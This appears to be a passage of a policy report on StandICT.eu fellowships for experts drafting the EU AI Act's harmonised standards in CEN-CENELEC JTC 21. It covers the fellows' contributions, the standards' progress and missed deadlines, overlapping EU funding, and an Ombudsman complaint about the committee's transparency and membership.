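For the ninth call, he described himself as editor of the framework's second part, on accuracy and robustness. An editor maintains the text and enters the changes the group agrees on. The framework now covers accuracy and robustness in separate parts, numbered 4 and 5.

Prinzie works for Omina Technologies in Belgium and has contributed to many of the same drafts without a listed leadership role. StandICT.eu's *Anita Prinzie* page sets out which article of the AI Act each draft is meant to cover:

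- risk management, Article 9
- bias, two points of Article 10(2)
- logging, transparency and human oversight, Articles 12 to 14
- accuracy and robustness, the first four paragraphs of Article 15

Her 2029 fellowship adds a technical report that explains to providers how the standards fit together.

Prinzie says that she reviews the drafts with small companies' "modest resources" in mind. She also describes the risk management draft, which sets requirements for consulting people a system might affect, or groups that can speak for them, when a provider writes its risk policy, plans its risk management and evaluates risks. If a system might interfere with a fundamental right that the law allows to be limited, the draft refers to a test of whether the interference is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The draft does not fix acceptable levels of risk, so providers have to set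 their own criteria. Prinzie does not say which of these provisions she wrote or changed.

According to StandICT.eu, Adrian Byrne of the Irish research centre CeADAR used a seventh-call fellowship to work on requirements for the bias standard, with a worked example of how to detect and reduce bias in systems that use tabular data.

Tiulkanov, of Responsible Innovations in France, submitted an eighth-call proposal that, according to its title, aimed to improve the standards on risk management and quality management. His only statement on StandICT.eu's list is that closer alignment with the AI Act will make compliance simpler and cheaper, especially for small firms. He may well have done substantial work, but the entry doesn't mention any comments he made, meetings he attended or clauses he worked on. StandICT.eu also labels him a 2029 fellow without listing a second proposal.

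Palme, the chief executive and co-founder of Palqee Technologies, won a fifth-call fellowship for work on logging and monitoring. She says on StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* page that she wanted European and international standards to develop in step and to be practical for start-ups like hers. This matters for logging because a company that sells the same system in several markets would not want to record the system's behaviour in several formats. She does not describe particular contributions on the page.

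Another fellow, Adam Smith of BCS, the British professional body for computing, had already worked on logging. He held a fellowship from the first call of 2023, according to StandICT.eu's *2023* list. Smith argued that clarity about which information to log would make compliance cheaper. He also suggested that standard logs could one day serve as a "black box" that someone could monitor while a high-risk system was running.

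### Consumers and civil society

Parie, an expert on bias testing from the Dutch foundation Stichting Algorithm Audit, joined the committee as a self-described newcomer to standardisation. The second-call fellowship enabled him to attend meetings of four JTC 21 working groups and of NEN, the Dutch standards body. He found the meetings "insightful".

Parie also argued that when a choice about an AI system sets one fundamental right against another, a panel of stakeholders should assess and resolve the conflict. He thought such panels would bring value judgements into democratic debate and give companies more legal certainty. He does not say in his statement whether any working group took up the idea.

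Grafenauer represents consumers for the DIN Verbraucherrat, the consumer council attached to the German standards body. He has held several fellowships, but only his fourth-call proposal, "Enhancing AI Standards for Consumer Protection and Compliance", was on AI. His proposal in the second call was on blockchain, in the seventh on personal data in blockchain systems, and in the ninth on the vocabulary of digital currencies.

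He describes his blockchain work in much more detail than his AI work. He says he led the creation of a European working group on blockchain and privacy and helped to start a standard there. On AI, he writes that standards will protect consumers and reduce burdens on small companies, but he doesn't name a standard or a contribution. StandICT.eu's page for the risk management standard lists him as an "involved fellow" and a convenor. This is weak evidence that he worked on that standard, because the equivalent page for the cybersecurity standard, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, also lists Marzia Bolpagni, whose own profile is entirely about digital construction. "Convenor" probably refers to his role in the blockchain group.

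### How the cases compare

The people with the most senior posts won repeat fellowships most often. Seyerlein-Klug, Davenport and Aufrant held ten fellowships between them in the 2026 edition, and all three won another in the 2029 edition. The scoring favours convenors because it rewards experience, and their job lasts for years, so they always have further work to propose. However, Prinzie has won four fellowships without a listed leadership role, and Tantar, who leads a working group, has only one in her profile.

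Repeat awards funded the same people to work on the same text for years. Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi, co-founder of the Italian company DEXAI, has five entries on StandICT.eu's *Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi* page, all for the trustworthiness framework. The first two are identical and may be duplicates. Francisco Medeiros-Filho, an independent consultant in Belgium, won five fellowships in the 2026 edition alone, all on AI cybersecurity. Committees benefit from members who know a draft's history, but it is hard to tell from the profiles what each new grant added because fellows reuse their statements. Aufrant's statement on small firms changes little between the second, fourth and sixth calls, and Davenport's statement for the ninth call repeats his statement for the seventh with one sentence added.

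Most of the nine come from companies or research institutions, but none come from a large company. Some other fellows do, including Sarah Oury of the IT firm Sopra Steria, who won a fellowship in spring 2026 for work on a "sustainable AI" standard.

Parie and Grafenauer, the two from civil society, held one AI fellowship each. Experts with other employers also worked on rights. Patricia Shaw, a consultant, won two fellowships to build protections for fundamental rights into AI standards. Alessio Tartaro, a doctoral candidate at the University of Sassari, won one to add children's protection to the risk management standard. An expert's employer therefore only roughly indicates the interests they bring to the committee. But a consumer council or a foundation can replace an expert who leaves, whereas Shaw's and Tartaro's contributions depended on them personally.

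The convenors worked at both the European and international levels. Davenport links JTC 21 to SC 42, and Aufrant chairs an international group while leading a national delegation to the European group. Prinzie, Nannini and Tiulkanov describe work only in JTC 21. Under the FAQs for the 2026 edition, evaluators would normally have rejected purely European proposals, yet these three won six fellowships in that edition. Their applications may have shown an international link that the profiles omit, or the evaluators may have made allowances for the AI Act well before StandICT.eu named JTC 21 as a priority in 2026.

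## What the fellowships produced, and how far they can be credited

StandICT.eu publishes results for the 2026 edition as a whole, without separate figures for AI. Across the 342 fellowships, it counts 243 contributions to new standards and 84 to revisions of existing ones, and credits fellows with helping to launch 47 working groups.

These numbers are hard to interpret because StandICT.eu does not define a contribution in its overview. A fellow who edited a whole standard and a fellow who commented on one draft might each count once. The two totals add up to 327, slightly less than the number of fellowships, so StandICT.eu may have recorded one contribution for almost every fellowship. In that case, the totals would reflect how many fellows worked on new or existing standards, but not how much they achieved. The count of 47 working groups, about one for every seven fellowships, is more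 concrete. But helping to launch a group could mean writing its proposal or only attending the first meeting, and several fellows may have reported the same group.

The overview also mentions 82 fellows who chaired or convened a committee or working group. Many of them probably held the post before they applied, so the figure is better evidence of who applied than of what the fellowships produced.

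StandICT.eu also sorts the fellowships by standards organisation. The entries add up to 341, so each fellowship apparently counts once. Six international bodies account for 198 fellowships (58%), including 90 at the joint committees of ISO and IEC. European bodies account for 117 (34%), a large share given the FAQs' warning about purely European work. CEN-CENELEC has 64 of these, which may include fellowships for joint committees other than JTC 21, such as JTC 13 on cybersecurity.

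Apart from the fellowships, StandICT.eu runs an online repository of standards with 120 entries for CEN and CENELEC. Each entry has a short abstract, which is useful for drafts that outsiders cannot easily read.

### The state of the AI Act standards

For AI, the list of standards that the Commission asked for is a firmer yardstick than the number of contributions. By late October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had finished one of them, EN 18286 on quality management. They adopted it on 12 July, and a Commission decision citing it in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. A provider that follows the standard can now claim a presumption of conformity for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires.

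The draft failed its public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes with a JTC 21 task group, reports that too few national bodies supported the draft and that their votes also fell short when weighted by population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed a response to them, and the experts then scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss the points that members wanted to reopen. At the €450 a day that StandICT.eu 2026 allowed, attending all five days would use €2,250 of a fellowship, before travel costs.

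The other standards are at various earlier stages:

| Standard | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | quality management | adopted in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | risk management | German public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229 | trustworthiness framework | on its way to the Commission for review in early 2026, before public enquiry; later split into five parts |
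| prEN 18282 | cybersecurity | draft published in June 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | bias | due to reach the Commission by 15 June 2026, before public enquiry |
| prEN 18284 | datasets | due to reach the Commission by 15 June 2026, before public enquiry |
| prEN 18285 | conformity assessment | in development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | logging | European enquiry until 10 February 2026 |

The dates for risk management come from DIN (2026), and most of the other stages come from the ETUC newsletter. The entry for conformity assessment comes from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. According to the data sheet, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and reports in total and has 35 more in development. Most of the 18 are not among those the Commission requested. One, for example, sets out the competences of professional AI ethicists.

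EN 18286 took five and a half months from the end of its enquiry to adoption, and three more to citation. At the same pace, the risk management standard would gain legal effect in the summer of 2027. This is only a rough estimate, because the texts differ and the committee now has some practice.

### The missed deadlines

The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline for the standards, April 2025, and its second, August 2025. They adopted EN 18286 fifteen months after the first deadline. Under the original AI Act, most of the high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August 2026, three weeks after that adoption and ten weeks before the standard had any legal effect.

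EU legislators postponed the duties shortly before they were due to start. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment dated 8 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law start on 2 August 2028. Legislators blamed both the "delayed preparation of standards" and member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities and procedures, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

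The fellowships therefore did not get the standards finished on time, and they were probably too small to do so. By the estimate above, the whole 2026 edition spent about €564,000 on AI, and only part of that went to JTC 21. A shortage of working days was not the only problem. According to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found fault with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Paid experts can help fix such faults, but the national bodies still have to agree on the result.

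### Tracing a result back to a fellowship

Crediting a fellowship with part of a standard requires knowing what the fellow changed in the text and whether the change would have happened without the grant. StandICT.eu relies largely on the fellows' own reports of what they changed.

Outsiders cannot easily check those reports. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part, and their code of conduct restricts experts from revealing other participants' identity or affiliation. A buyer of EN 18286 can read the final clauses but cannot find out who proposed them.

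StandICT.eu's repository entry for EN 18286 gives some fellows too much credit and others none. It lists two "involved fellows", Christian Grafenauer and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, and labels both "convenor", although neither leads WG 2, the group that wrote the standard. It omits Emilia Tantar, who does lead WG 2, and Luca Nannini, who reports working on the standard.

The best-supported result is probably the Technical Coherence Forum, which Lauriane Aufrant says JTC 21 created on her initiative. The Commission confirmed in its reply that the forum exists and that officials regularly take part. The forum deals with one of the faults that officials found in the drafts, the poor fit between standards. Even here, the fellowship may not have been decisive, because standards work is part of Aufrant's job and she might well have proposed the forum without it.

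The money probably made more difference to newcomers such as Jurriaan Parie than to experts whose jobs included standards work, but those experts are more likely to have shaped the text of the standards.

StandICT.eu could test whether its fellowships made a difference with data it already has. Applicants who scored just above the cut-off should be similar to those who scored just below it. If the funded group later attended more meetings, edited more drafts or stayed in their committees longer, the grants would be a plausible cause. The 2026 edition rejected 619 applications, so there would be enough cases across all topics, though perhaps not for AI alone. A short survey asking rejected applicants whether they did the work anyway would also help. StandICT.eu's overview contains neither such a comparison nor such a survey.

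### Other EU money for the same work

In addition to the EU-funded fellowships, the European Commission has given CEN-CENELEC several grants specifically for the AI Act standards, according to the Commission's FAQ, which does not state the sums. These grants may have sped up the same drafts that the fellowships supported.

The Commission also supports four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standards work. Its reply to the Ombudsman gives the average yearly amounts:

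| Organisation | Represents | EU funding per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | workers | €366,000 |

Together they receive about €4.2 million a year, roughly the amount StandICT.eu 2029 has for three years. The money covers all their standards work, not just AI, and the Commission does not say how much of it goes to JTC 21.

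The one finished standard, EN 18286, came from WG 2. SBS, which has its own EU funding, holds the group's convenorship, and the person leading the group had also held a fellowship. Employers paid for some of the other members' time. The Commission and StandICT.eu have not published figures that would allow credit for the standard to be divided among these sources.

### Who sits in JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about the committee to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It asked for the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and secure a better balance of interests.

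In its reply of February 2026, the Commission defended the role of industry, arguing that writing technical specifications takes industrial expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness task group, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

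The survey is better evidence than either side had before, but ETUC's newsletter warns that the 146 responses, from 195 eligible participants, may not be representative. If just over half of the respondents, 74 people, came from outside industry, they would make up 38% of the committee even if everyone who did not respond worked for a company, so industry could have a majority, but not an overwhelming one.

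It is less clear who the "independents" are. A self-employed consultant may work mainly for large technology companies, which is why the campaigners want consultants to name their clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because a company that pays someone to follow JTC 21 full time can comment on every draft, while a volunteer may manage one or two.

Research on international standards bodies gives the complaint some support. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) reports that industry is the largest group at ISO and can steer its choices. This matters in Europe because about a third of CEN's publications come from ISO. However, the studies the paper cites on these two points date from 2004 and 2006, long before the AI committees existed.

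All four EU-funded organisations follow JTC 21. ANEC has experts in every working group and ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, while ECOS mostly monitors the work. The Commission also named three other civil society organisations, 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit, as active participants. Algorithm Audit is Parie's foundation, so a fellowship helped pay for some of the participation that the Commission cited in its defence.

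The Commission responded to the campaigners' proposals by arguing that the rules for its own expert groups would not suit a standards committee. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone whose employer sells AI systems. This is a reasonable objection to copying the conflict rule, but publishing affiliations would not exclude anybody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing them would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model.

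The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's Court of Justice had required access to finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviewed their standards properly before approving them, but she encouraged it to press them for more transparency and made a series of suggestions.

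### What the fellowships change

StandICT.eu already provides a little of the transparency that the campaigners want. It publishes profiles that give the names and organisations of its fellows, including many in JTC 21. But the profiles cover only people who won a grant, and they do not name consultants' clients.

The fellowships also bring in small firms and academics, but they don't limit how many people a large company sends. Societal groups have received few of them, and cost is only one obstacle to these groups taking part. In its reply, the Commission also mentions the length of the process, how standards organisations are governed and a lack of standards skills.

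National bodies decide whether to approve a draft, and a fellowship does not give its holder a vote. These bodies rejected the first version of EN 18286, for example. A fellow can write text, submit comments and try to persuade the national delegation, but the delegation can vote against the fellow's advice.

JTC 21's chair was a member of StandICT.eu's advisory group, according to Muscella, Marill and colleagues' 2023 report on the first call. Membership did not give the chair control over the grants, because external evaluators rank the proposals.

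Gornet and Maxwell argue that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a court has to judge them. Better representation would not solve this problem. The risk management draft leaves part of it to companies by requiring providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. More consumer or civil society experts could tighten the procedure for setting those criteria, but the provider would still make the first judgement about its own system.
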